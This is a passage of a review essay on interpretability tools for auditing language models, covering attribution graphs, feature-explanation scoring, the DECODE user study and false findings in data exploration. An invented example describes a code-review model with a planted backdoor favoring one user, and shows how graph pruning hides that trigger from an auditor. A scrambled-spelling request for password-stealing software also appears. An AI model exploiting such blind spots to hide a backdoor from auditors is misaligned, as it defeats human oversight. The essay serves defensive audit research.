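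The researchers first train a transcoder. A sparse autoencoder copies an activation, whereas a transcoder takes the input of a layer's neurons and predicts their combined output, by way of a few active features. It can therefore stand in for the neurons. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and of every later one:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{k\to\ell}\,a^{k}.$$

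Here $x^{\ell}$ is the running list at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ contains the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the prediction of the neurons' real output, $y^{\ell}$. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

The replacement model is the original model with $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ in place of $y^{\ell}$ at every layer. Its errors build up from layer to layer, so the researchers make a corrected version for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt, record how much each token draws on each earlier token (the attention pattern) and some scaling factors, and hold these values fixed in the corrected version. They also record the difference $y^{\ell}-\hat{y}^{\ell}$ for every layer and token and add it back. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, however poor the transcoder is.

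The recorded differences appear in the graph as error nodes. An error node can influence other nodes, but it has no incoming edges because the transcoder does not explain what produced it. The graph's other nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the model's most likely next tokens.

The weight of the edge from a feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\right)^{\top} J_{\ell}\; W_{enc,t}.$$

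The sum measures how much each unit of $s$'s activation raises or lowers $t$. For each layer, $J_{\ell}$ carries what $s$ adds there forward through the fixed attention patterns, and the sum compares the result with the direction that activates $t$. The edge weight is the sum times $s$'s activation, so a sum of 0.25 and an activation of 2 give a weight of 0.5. All the edges into $t$ add up to its value before the JumpReLU threshold.

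A graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The researchers take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total going into the same target. If $M$ is the table of these shares, then

$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I-M)^{-1} - I$$

gives the influence of every node on every other over all paths. They rank the nodes by their influence on the output, keep the top ones that together hold about 80% of it, and then keep the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and all but one in 500 of the edges.

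Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes, so people combine them. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG", three features are active on "Digital". They respond to the word in different cases and contexts, but all that matters here is that it starts with D, so Ameisen and colleagues merge them into one supernode. They grouped features by hand because no automated method they tried could produce all the groupings they needed. Their final diagrams are neat partly because of this grouping and partly because they leave out features that the researchers consider necessary but boring. The researchers also deliberately didn't measure how much of the model's behaviour the diagrams explain.

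### A path that pruning removes

In an invented example, a model that reviews computer code has a planted fault that makes it favor submissions from user 4417. It answered "approve" to one of them. The table gives the weight of each edge in a small graph of this answer, with the edge's share of the target's total input in brackets.

| Source | Edge to the feature "say approve" | Edge to the output "approve" |
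|---|---|---|
| Feature "tidy code" | 4.0 (80%) | 2.0 (20%) |
| Feature "user 4417" | 0.5 (10%) | 0.5 (5%) |
| Error node | 0.5 (10%) | 1.5 (15%) |
| Feature "say approve" | | 6.0 (60%) |

A node's influence on the output is its direct share plus the share that it has through other nodes:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{tidy code} &: 0.20 + 0.60 \times 0.80 = 0.68\\
\text{say approve} &: 0.60\\
\text{error node} &: 0.15 + 0.60 \times 0.10 = 0.21\\
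\text{user 4417} &: 0.05 + 0.60 \times 0.10 = 0.11
\end{aligned}$$

Leaving out the input tokens for simplicity, the total is 1.60. The first two nodes account for 1.28, exactly 80%, so pruning keeps them and removes the others. The auditor sees a path from "tidy code" to "say approve" to "approve", which looks like a good reason to approve the code.

But suppose the score for "reject" is 9.5. The edges into "approve" add up to 10.0, so the model approves the code. Without the feature for user 4417, which is the weakest node in the graph, "say approve" would fall from 5.0 to 4.5 and contribute 5.4 instead of 6.0. The direct edge of 0.5 would also disappear. The score for "approve" would then be 8.9, and the model would reject the code.

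Pruning ranks nodes by how much they contribute to a score, but an auditor looking for a rare behaviour wants to know what made the model give one answer instead of another. She could make a second graph for the same code with a different user number and compare the two graphs before pruning. Ameisen and colleagues recommend such prompt pairs for a related problem. However, she can choose the right pair only if she already suspects that the user number affects the answer.

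The auditor wouldn't notice the problem from the usual quality scores. One of them, the replacement score, is the share of the output's influence that can be traced back to the input tokens through features. It is 0.79 in the full graph, because only the error node's 0.21 is untraceable. After pruning it is 0.68, because removed nodes count as errors. The auditor can't tell from the lower score that the missing 0.11 was the fault.

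### How closely the graphs match the model

Ameisen and colleagues measured fidelity in several ways.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Replacement model, without corrections, predicts the same next token as the 18-layer model | 50% of prompts |
| Error in reproducing the neurons' output | 11.5% (18-layer model), 21.7% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) |
| Rank correlation between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of switching it off | 0.72 |
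| Similarity in direction between the effects of a change in the corrected replacement model and in the original, one layer later | about 0.8 |

The first figure is a little pessimistic, because the researchers chose prompts on which the model was right but less than 80% confident. The third, an average over 20 prompts, is fairly encouraging. The fourth gets much worse several layers later, which is a concern for anyone who relies on a long path.

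A second score, completeness, gives partial credit by measuring the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features and tokens rather than errors, with more weight on influential nodes. By this measure, a graph small enough to understand at a glance leaves out a good deal. For one acronym prompt, keeping 95% of the influence left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87. The default of 80% left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, and 70% left 27 nodes and 0.58.

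The researchers test individual paths by changing features in the original model. When they reversed the features for a number ending in 6 in the sum 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as though it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. But reversing the features for the 9 produced 91, while the same reasoning would give 92. These tests are easier to pass than they look. With attention held fixed, a direct edge is almost certain to pass, so only effects further along the path are informative. The researchers also usually tried the change over different ranges of layers and reported the range with the largest effect.

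For some prompts the graphs are nearly useless. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software in a request with scrambled spelling and capitals. The model refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they couldn't trace the refusal to its source. This is a bad sign for audits, because auditors expect to find trouble in unusual inputs, and a transcoder has seen few of them in training.

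Attribution graphs also hold attention fixed, so they don't explain why the model attends to particular tokens. When a multiple-choice question asked when World War II ended, the model correctly picked option B, and the graph traced this to a feature that is active on tokens after "(B)". It didn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right, because that step depends on which tokens the model attends to. By default, the graphs leave out inactive features, even though a feature's inactivity can explain the output. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for known names suppress "can't answer" features, and the model may invent an answer when this suppression happens by mistake.

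Other groups have since replicated many of the original findings, though mostly on small models, according to a joint report by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode. When Gemma-2-2B completes "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", for example, features for Texas are active before features for saying "Austin", but shortcuts also lead straight from Dallas to Austin. By the time of the report, people had made over 7,000 attribution graphs on Neuronpedia.

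The joint report describes several problems with attribution graphs. In many cases, error nodes still block the important paths. Each graph also shows only how the model handled one prompt, such as 57 + 39, not how it adds in general. The features can also misrepresent the form of a computation. Other researchers have evidence that language models store numbers on a kind of spiral and add them using trigonometry, but attribution graphs for addition show a collection of lookup tables. If the spiral account is right, a graph can predict the correct answer while misrepresenting how the model reached it.

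Such case studies seldom report how many graphs the researchers examined before choosing one. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026), which adapts the method to image generators with the same two pruning thresholds, does report its selection process. The researchers inspected about 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs. They kept a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the test succeeded. In ten of their experiments, the judges didn't know which images the researchers had changed. Audit reports could easily include the same information.

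### Automatic groups and changes from the display

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) quotes an estimate that an experienced person takes around two hours to read the graph for one prompt by hand. The paper's method sorts the features of a graph into supernodes automatically. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five similar prompts, called probes, about them. The program records where each feature is most active across the probes, and fixed rules assign it a role. For example, if a feature peaks on the same meaningful word in at least 80% of the probes, the program treats it as a detector for that word.

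The probes help identify what a feature does. For example, one feature is active on "is" in "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", so it appears to respond to that word. Across the probes, however, it is active on "is", "the" and "as", always just before "capital", so the program labels it as a feature that makes the model say "capital".

Birardi and Paulo tested the feature groups by trying to swap one answer for another in Gemma-2-2B. They suppressed the groups for one state, boosted those for another, and checked whether the model named the second state's capital. It did so for 73% of 2,450 pairs of states, compared with 0.7% when they used the same number of random features from the same layers and 4% when they used the most influential features in the graph. In three other subjects, the swap worked for 78% of pairs for book authors, 42% for company founders and 19% for painters,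 compared with at most 8% for random features. These are best-case figures, since the researchers tried up to seven combinations of groups for each pair and searched for a good intervention strength. The controls also had several attempts, though, and the difference in attempts is far too small to explain the gaps for states and books.

They could compare their groups with human ones for only a single graph, the one about Dallas.

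| Dallas graph | Automatic groups | Human groups |
|---|---|---|
| Features in groups | 458 | 21 |
| Number of groups | 8 | 5 |
| Completeness | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Replacement score | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Successful swaps to Austin, out of 49 | 40 | 38 |

The automatic groups cover more of the model's computation than the human ones, but they contain over twenty times as many features, and the difference in successful swaps is negligible. The program made the groups for the other 49 states in both versions, so the human version was also partly automatic.

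In three of the four subjects, the random control features suppressed the original answer even more than the chosen features did, although they didn't lead the model to the new one. So if an auditor switches off some features and a harmful answer disappears, she may have found its cause or only disturbed the model. She should also switch off random features, or check that boosting the suspected ones produces the behaviour.

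The probes are less helpful for finding something unexpected, because they come from the concepts that a language model identified in the prompt, and a hidden trigger is unlikely to be among them. In the Dallas graph, 724 of the 1,182 features were outside the eight groups. An auditor would want to look at some of these ungrouped features, and a display could make them easy to open.

*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) combines the whole process in one open library, from training a cross-layer transcoder to labeling its features and displaying the graphs. Users can group features on the screen, draw edges between the groups, and change a whole group to see the effect. The display is built on circuit-tracer, an open library that grew out of the Anthropic work. Anyone can download circuit-tracer from PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page and use it to compute graphs, view them in a browser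 and set features to any value. Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. They tested whether the software works and how fast it runs, but not whether people reach correct conclusions with it.

The training may be the more valuable part for auditors, because those with enough time and access could train their own transcoder on text of their choice, including text they suspect contains triggers, instead of relying on one from the company. Draye and colleagues trained a transcoder with about a million features for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that one with 5 million features for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model would take about 3,800 processor-hours. The largest current models would presumably require far more processing time.

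*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a code library with no visual display. It looks for circuits, the parts of a model that produce a particular behaviour. It searches among the model's own components, such as groups of neurons, instead of transcoder features. Most of its 13 search methods need pairs of prompts, one that shows the behaviour and a similar one that doesn't, so the library suits an auditor who already suspects a particular behaviour.

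To test a circuit, a researcher switches off everything outside it and checks whether the behaviour survives. "Switching off" can mean setting activations to zero, to their average, or to their values on some other input. Seth and colleagues cite earlier work in which this choice alone reversed the ranking of search methods, so their library, CircuitKIT, runs six different checks. An auditor could make and record the choice before seeing any results. CircuitKIT makes this fairly easy, because users can specify an entire analysis in a text file that others can rerun.

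## Studies of experts using these tools on language models

One language model writes most of the labels in a feature browser, and another usually produces the quality scores beside them. *DECODE* lets a person check both. Kim and colleagues had three researchers use it to sort all 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder into five categories, then compared the results with a set of reference labels. Few other studies have tried to measure whether people who use a display judge features correctly. The researchers checked whether the features and their explanations were sound, but did not look for harmful behaviour in the model itself. Kim and colleagues see this checking as preparation for work such as a safety audit.

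### How language models explain features and score the explanations

The usual method for explaining features comes from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers run ten million tokens of text through a model and record where each feature is active. They then give 40 short passages, with the active tokens highlighted, to another language model, the explainer, and ask what the passages have in common. One feature was active on "will return to about its", "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back". The explainer wrote that it responds to prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often indicating a return. The researchers estimate that explaining a million features this way would cost about $200.

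Showing the explainer passages from the whole range of activation strengths has a drawback too, because the explanation can become too broad to be useful.

DECODE rates each explanation with three scores that Paulo and colleagues introduced. Each runs from 0 to 1, and guessing should give about 0.5.

- **Detection:** a language model, the scorer, reads the explanation and a mixture of passages, and decides for each passage whether the feature is active on it.
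- **Fuzz:** the scorer reads passages in which some tokens are marked, and decides whether the marks are on the tokens that activate the feature or on random ones.
- **Embedding:** a small network turns the explanation and the passages into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. The score is the chance that a random active passage is closer to the explanation than a random inactive one.

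Suppose two active passages have similarities of 0.8 and 0.5 to the explanation, and two inactive ones have similarities of 0.6 and 0.2. The active passage scores higher in three of the four active-inactive pairs, so the embedding score is 0.75.

A difference between the fuzz and detection scores can show that an explanation is too broad. Suppose a feature is active on "the" only in legal contracts, and its explanation is "the word 'the'". The fuzz score will be high, because marks on "the" are easy to tell from marks on random words. The detection score will be about 0.5, because nearly every passage contains "the". But with a rarer word, an explanation with the same kind of mistake can score well on both tests. If a feature is active on "bank" only in passages about rivers, the explanation "the word 'bank'" will probably score well, because few randomly chosen inactive passages mention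 a bank of any kind.

None of the three scores measures what a feature does to the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9b that makes the model write words related to reputation, although no simple description fits the passages that activate it. Its detection score was only 0.6, so an auditor who skipped features with poor scores would miss it.

The scores also depend on choices that shouldn't matter. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested four scores, including detection and fuzz, on two models. They varied the text collection, the random sample of passages, the explainer and the wording of the explanation. Together these choices affected the scores more than the design of the sparse autoencoder did. Some of the effect of the text collection may be real, because a feature can be specific to one kind of text, but this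 can't explain the effect of drawing a new sample from the same collection. With a new sample, the ten features with the highest detection scores were hardly more likely than chance to stay in the top ten. Fuzz scores were unreliable even when only the wording of the explanation changed. An auditor who opens features in order of their scores is therefore using an order that depends partly on chance.

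A high fuzz score may not require an explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored fuzz tests for 500 features on Neuronpedia. The active passages in these tests are 17 tokens long, and in 91% of them the strongest activation is on the middle token. Chen tried a rule that ignores the explanation and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked. Averaged over active and inactive passages, the rule was right 97.9% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the explanation.

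The website doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code. When the inactive passages had random marks instead, the rule was right 88.0% of the time and no longer clearly better than the language models. The language models don't seem to have used the shortcut, though Chen had only 16 test items per model to check this. Kim and colleagues ran their own scoring, so Chen's percentages don't apply to DECODE. But anyone who reports such scores could also report how a rule like Chen's does on the same items.

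Some evidence also supports automatic scoring. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated explanations without seeing an automatic system's scores. They agreed with the system on whether an explanation was good enough to pass for 38 and 37 of 40 features, respectively. However, they were rating plausibility, and a plausible explanation can be wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a harder test, in which people read an explanation and two passages with similar meanings, then choose the one that activates the feature. The similarity of the passages makes an explanation like "the word 'bank'" much more likely to fail. Three people chose correctly for an average of 43.67 out of 50 features, compared with 25 expected from guessing.

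### Measuring agreement between explainers

Features don't come with correct explanations, so Kim and colleagues borrowed an idea from social research, where several people code the same interview independently and then compare their codes. DECODE has explanations from three language models, Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. It splits each explanation into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. Each phrase from explainer $e$ has a weight of $1/p_e$, where $p_e$ is the number of phrases that the explainer wrote, so that a wordy explainer doesn't count for more than a brief one. The consensus score for a feature is

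$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \frac{|E_k|-1}{N-1}\sum_{(e,j)\in C_k}\frac{1}{p_e},$$

where $N$ is the number of explainers, $C_k$ is a group of phrases, and $|E_k|$ is the number of explainers who contributed to the group.

Suppose the first of three explainers wrote two phrases, the other two wrote one each, and one phrase from each explainer has the same meaning. The weights in this group are 0.5, 1 and 1, which add up to 2.5. All three explainers contributed, so the sum is multiplied by 2/2, or 1. The leftover phrase is in its own group, which is multiplied by 0/2 and adds nothing. The consensus score is 2.5/3, or 0.83. If the third explainer had written something unrelated, the matching group would have weights of 0.5 and 1 and a multiplier of 1/2, and the score would drop to 0.25.

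Three language models can also give the same wrong explanation. If all three described Neuronpedia's "DEN" spelling feature as a density feature, the feature would get a consensus score of 1. Kim and colleagues recognize that explainers may share biases, and they show the detection, fuzz and embedding scores next to the consensus as a check. This check is only partly separate, because Llama did the detection and fuzz scoring and also wrote one of the three explanations.

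### Three stages and a classifier

DECODE splits the work into stages so that the user answers one kind of question at a time. In Stage 1, the user compares pairs of similar features, such as the two "sta" features. One expert noticed that one was active on "station", "static" and "Stanford", and the other only on "state". Each feature's explanation was accurate, and the expert could see that the split was arbitrary only by comparing the two. Kim and colleagues classify this as Incoherent Splitting.

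In stage 2, the user reads a feature's activating examples and decides whether the explanations fit them. If they do, the feature is Well-Explained. Otherwise it goes to stage 3, where the user decides what went wrong:

- **Missed Syntax:** the explanations leave out a pattern on the surface of the text, such as a shared prefix.
- **Missed Context:** they leave out a shared topic or tone.
- **Noisy Activation:** the passages have nothing recognizable in common.

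Better explanations would fix the first two, but Noisy Activation is a fault of the sparse autoencoder, and researchers would have to retrain it.

In each stage, a classifier learns from the user's labels and labels the remaining candidates. DECODE first sorts the candidates into 20 clusters (30 in stage 3) and suggests that the user label the most typical member of each. It then suggests cases where the classifier is uncertain. Later it looks for cases where the classifier is confident but two other classifiers, trained in different ways, disagree with it. A chart shows how many of the classifier's answers changed after each new label. When few change, the user can let the classifier label every case above a chosen confidence level.

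In stages 2 and 3, the classifier's only input is 11 numbers for each feature, which summarize the feature's scores, how much the explainers agree and how the feature activates. The classifier doesn't read any passages. The numbers may be enough to tell a well-explained feature from a noisy one, but they would not help to extend a label such as "dangerous" from one feature to others, because a feature for recipes and a feature for explosives can have nearly identical numbers.

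### What the three experts achieved

The three experts had each researched interpretability for one to three years. One held a master's degree and two were PhD students. After a 30-minute tutorial, each went through the three stages in about two hours.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the task, in minutes | 127 | 112 | 132 |
| Labels given by hand | 138 | 167 | 168 |
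| Macro-F1, all labels | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Macro-F1, hand labels only | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Macro-F1, spread labels only | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

F1 combines two ways of being right about a category. Precision is the share of the features an expert put in the category that belong there, and recall is the share of those that belong there that the expert put in it. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

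If an expert labels 20 features Missed Context, and 5 of them are among the 11 that belong in that category, precision is 0.25, recall is 0.45 and F1 is 0.32. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the five categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. Of the 233 features in Kim and colleagues' comparison, only 16 were Missed Syntax and 11 were Missed Context. An expert who mislabeled these 27 and labeled the rest correctly would be right on 88% of the features but have a macro-F1 of at most 0.60.

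Kim and colleagues also sorted the features without a person, using fixed rules based on the automatic scores and the similarity of the features' directions. The rules got a macro-F1 of 0.36, and each expert scored only 0.01 to 0.05 higher. That lead means little, because one category has 11 features, so a single different answer changes its recall by nine percentage points.

The totals hide a large difference in the kinds of mistake.

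| Share of the category recovered | Rules based on scores | Individual experts |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent Splitting | 77% | 23–44% |
| Well-Explained | 84% | 55–75% |
| Noisy Activation | 10% | 67–87% |

The automatic rules accepted 58% of the noisy features as Well-Explained. This is probably the worst mistake in the table for an auditor, because she would trust a label on a feature that has no clear meaning, whereas rejecting a good explanation mostly wastes her time. The experts' recall for noisy features slightly overstates their skill, since they and their classifiers put 43–46% of all features in that category and would have identified almost half of the noisy ones by chance. They also missed most of the split concepts.

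### What the 233 reference features can show

Kim and colleagues raised macro-F1 to 0.62 by combining the three experts' labels, preferring hand labels to spread ones and settling disagreements by majority. But they had chosen the 233 reference features because at least one expert had labeled each by hand, so the combined score measures hand labels and is about the same as each expert's hand labels got alone. Replacing spread labels with hand labels added a net 158 correct answers, summed over the three sessions, while majority voting added a net 9.

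We can infer little from the combined score about the other 16,151 features, which have only spread labels. On the reference features, spread labels scored between 0.23 and 0.29. Kim and colleagues point out that DECODE is designed to suggest ambiguous features, so the classifiers may do better on ordinary ones. That is plausible, but they didn't measure it. One of the experts suggested showing the user a random sample of the automatically labeled features. Checking a sample of 200 would give the share of correct labels to within about seven percentage points, and would take about seven hours if done as fast as Kim and colleagues made the reference labels.

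One of the paper's authors and an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, independently labeled the features to create the reference labels. The author then read the model's reasons before choosing the final labels. The author couldn't see the experts' labels, which is a useful precaution. Still, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, the scores measure how well the experts agreed with one person's understanding of the categories. The experts also disagreed with one another, mainly about how strict to be before calling a feature noisy.

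The totals for the rare categories are too unstable to use, because a few labels can spread to many features. Expert 1 labeled three features Missed Syntax by hand and ended up with 70, while Expert 2 labeled six and ended up with 1,187.

The experts' main conclusion, that most failures come from the sparse autoencoder and not from the explainers, is better supported. Noisy Activation made up between 69% and 81% of the failures they labeled by hand in stage 3. Its share of all features is less certain. DECODE sends features with an average score below 0.35 straight to stage 3, and Kim and colleagues chose this default partly because it divides the features into two roughly equal groups. The default may therefore explain why all three experts ended up with about half of the features Well-Explained.

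The 233 reference features are 1.4% of the total, so a random selection of that size would have about a 7% chance of including at least one of five features related to a fault.

### Reading the machine's answer first

In stage 2, DECODE shows the activating examples above the explainers' consensus so that users can form their own idea first. Experts 1 and 3 worked in this order, but Expert 2 read the consensus first. For feature 10361, the consensus was the idea of "missing", so Expert 2 searched the examples for it, found few matches and rejected the explanations. In stage 3, the expert looked again, noticed phrases such as "citation omitted", and changed the label to Well-Explained. The same thing happened with two other features.

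Kim and colleagues call this anchoring, the tendency to stick too closely to the first answer one sees. In this example the machine's explanation was right, and the expert rejected it after looking for too literal a match. A wrong explanation could do more harm if it led someone to see a pattern that isn't there. The evidence from DECODE is thin, though, because it comes from three features and one expert, who chose the reading order.

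Larger studies of other tasks suggest the risk is real. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), people labeled short texts with or without suggestions from a language model. Those who saw suggestions chose labels that overlapped much more with the model's. All five annotators were also more likely to agree when the suggestions were already filled in on the screen. This is a problem for audits that treat agreement between experts as a sign of reliability, because experts may agree only because they have all read the same machine explanation.

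*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) reports two experiments with 713 participants, in which the order of an AI system's outputs within and between sessions had only small effects on the quality of people's feedback. But the experiments didn't compare people who saw the machine's answer before the evidence with people who saw it afterwards, which is the comparison that matters for DECODE.

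A simple remedy is to hide the machine's answer until the person has given one. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) did this when people labeled text in several languages. The model's answers were still useful afterward, because they included some correct labels that the annotators had missed. DECODE could ask users to type a few words about the examples before it reveals the consensus. In an audit, this would also record what the auditor thought before seeing the machine's answer.

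Kim and colleagues recommend that tools enforce this order, but DECODE doesn't yet. In stage 1, it even shows the highest-scoring explanation above each feature's examples, as a starting point for the user.

### Studies that measured satisfaction or comprehension

Other user studies of such tools were less demanding for participants. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool that finds features related to a concept the user types in. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, which ranks features by how they relate to a text classifier's predictions and errors. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a website for people with less experience, which adds written explanations to several kinds of diagram, including attribution graphs.

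| Tool | Participants | Main task | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| DECODE | 3 interpretability researchers | Sort 16,384 features into five categories | Agreement with reference labels |
| ConceptViz | 12 computer science students | Find a feature for "negative emotions", then explore freely | Ratings and interviews |
| SAEfarer | 5 PhD students in related fields | Explore a news classifier for 30 minutes | Interviews |
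| ELIA | 18 computer science undergraduates | Use three pages of analyses | Ratings, interviews and nine multiple-choice questions |

Participants in the ConceptViz study gave the tool average ratings between 4.33 and 4.67 out of 5. They also had to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions". Their choices could have been used to measure correctness, or at least agreement, but Li and colleagues don't report them. All 12 participants said they would use the tool again, but this doesn't show that their conclusions were right.

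One of its displays would still be useful in an audit. It places passages on a grid by how strongly they activate the feature and how similar they are to the explanation. If the explanation is good, the passages lie near the diagonal. In a demonstration, a user opened a feature explained as "references to plants and plant-related topics" and noticed that a passage about a factory lay far from the diagonal. An average score would have hidden this exception.

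SAEfarer's ranking suits users who have data labeled with correct answers. A user can, for example, search for features that are often active on science articles the model mistakes for business news. SAEfarer takes the articles that activate each feature and calculates the percentage on which the model makes this mistake. A feature active on only two articles, both misclassified this way, would score 100%, so users also need to check how often each feature is active.

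The participants' complaints are the most useful part of the SAEfarer study. The tool shows only a few words around each activation, and some participants couldn't tell whether the model had misclassified an article or the dataset's label was wrong. They wanted to read the whole article. Copying a passage into the tool's test box didn't always help, because the rest of the article can affect the activations. Kerrigan and colleagues checked during practice that participants could read the displays correctly, but didn't check the conclusions participants reached in the main task.

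Eidt and Feldhus measured correctness with three questions on each of ELIA's three pages. Novices got 95% right, intermediate users 98% and experts 100%. The correlation between experience and correct answers was not significant, and Eidt and Feldhus suggest that the tool reduced the barriers for beginners. But the questions may have been easy. With scores this close to the maximum, experience had little room to make a difference, and with 18 participants the measured correlation of 0.30 is compatible with anything from about −0.2 to 0.7. Nobody answered the questions without the written explanations, so we can't tell from the study how much the explanations helped. Participants also often relied on the person running the session for context.

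ELIA checks its own explanations. A vision-language model writes each explanation and then lists the factual claims in it. A program compares claims about numbers with the underlying data, so it should catch a mistake about which layer had the strongest activation. The same vision-language model judges whether vaguer claims are plausible. Between 87% and 100% of the claims passed, depending on the type of analysis.

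The checker accepted some of the vaguer claims because they matched general principles about language models. One such claim was that the early layers break down the basic elements of the input, which fits the principle that early layers handle grammar and simple patterns. That principle may well hold for most models, but an auditor needs to know whether it holds for the model being audited.

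## Experiments on false findings in interactive data exploration

An analyst can also reach a false conclusion without help from a language model, by looking at so many displays that one shows a striking pattern by chance. Researchers have measured how often this happens to people who explore tables of data. The participants looked at charts of data about shoppers, sleepers and shops, not at a model's internals, so the error rates may not carry over to feature browsers. But in feature browsers too, the probability of seeing a striking pattern by chance rises with the number of displays viewed.

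### How looking turns into testing

Suppose an analyst compares two groups in a chart and takes notice only if the difference is so large that chance alone would produce it 5% of the time. She is running an informal significance test. If she looks at $n$ unrelated charts of pure noise, her chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-0.05)^n,$$

which is 40% for ten charts and 64% for twenty. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. She will probably report the chart that stood out, and her readers won't know about the other 19.

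*Towards Accessible Data Analysis* (Zgraggen, 2018) gives the example of Jean, who works for a charity and wants to know which thank-you gifts persuade new donors to give again. He looks at ten years of records, one chart per year. In most years about half of the donors gave again, but noticeably more did in 2016, when the gift was a USB drive. Jean concludes that people liked the USB drive, but the records are random numbers. A test of the 2016 figures alone gives a p-value of 0.028, which means that chance would produce a difference at least this large 2.8% of the time, so a colleague who ran only that test would agree with Jean. Correcting for all ten charts raises the p-value to 0.306.

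The formula assumes that the looks are independent, but in practice they often overlap. If all twenty charts showed the same data in different colors, the chance of at least one false alarm would still be 5%. If they consisted of five groups of four near-copies, it would be about $1-0.95^5$, or 23%. The average number of false alarms is one per twenty looks in every case, so when charts overlap, an auditor is less likely to see any false alarms but more likely to see several together. A sparse autoencoder may split one concept into several features, so an auditor who finds four suspicious features may have only one piece of evidence.

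Software can make many comparisons without the user noticing. Suppose a classifier gets 10% of articles wrong, and each of 16,384 features is active on just three articles. Even if no feature is related to the errors, each has a 0.1% chance of being active only on misclassified articles, so about 16 will be by chance. A ranking by error rate, like the one in SAEfarer, would put these 16 at the top.

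### An experiment with known answers

In *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) generated data with known patterns so they could measure how often people report patterns that aren't real. The 28 participants were students, not professional analysts, but all had taken introductory statistics and had some experience with analysis tools. Each had up to 15 minutes to explore a table using bar charts and heat maps in coordinated views. The table described either customers of an invented shopping website or subjects of an invented sleep study. The researchers told participants that it was a small but representative sample and asked for "any reliable observations" about the wider population.

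Every participant got a different table, with 300 or 1,000 rows. The researchers paired the columns at random and gave each pair a correlation of random strength. Columns from different pairs were unrelated. The shopping table had 12 columns, so 6 of the 66 possible pairs had a real relationship. In the sleep table, 5 of 45 did.

A statement that two columns were related was true if they belonged to the same pair. For more complicated statements, such as one about the average age of customers in a region, the researchers generated 100 million rows from the same model and tested the statement on those. They left out six statements that participants had based on outside knowledge, a misread chart or the like, and scored the remaining 155. The averages per participant that Zgraggen reports imply these totals:

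| Participant's statement | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| There is a pattern | 28 | 91 |
| There is no pattern | 35 | 1 |

On average, 62.5% of a participant's statements were false, as were 74% of their claims that a pattern existed. Participants were nearly always right when they said there was no pattern, but this was easy because there were so few real relationships.

The multiple comparisons problem explains only part of this result. After the session, each participant watched a recording of it, overlaid with their eye movements, and explained what they had been comparing at each step. This revealed 620 unreported comparisons, which brought the total to 775 when added to the 155 statements. Even if all 775 had been comparisons of pure noise, testing them at a 5% threshold would have produced about 39 false findings, but participants reported 91. They must have been accepting much weaker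 patterns than an ordinary test would.

The researchers then turned each statement into a statistical test and checked which claims survived.

| Check | False share of the claimed patterns |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Test on the same data, corrected for the reported statements | 11% |
| Test on the same data, corrected for the unreported comparisons too | about 5% |
| Test on new data of the same size | about 5% |

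Testing on the same data removed most of the false findings, but it left about twice the 5% that the correction is supposed to allow. The participants had chosen statements that looked striking in those data, so testing on the same data was biased toward confirming them.

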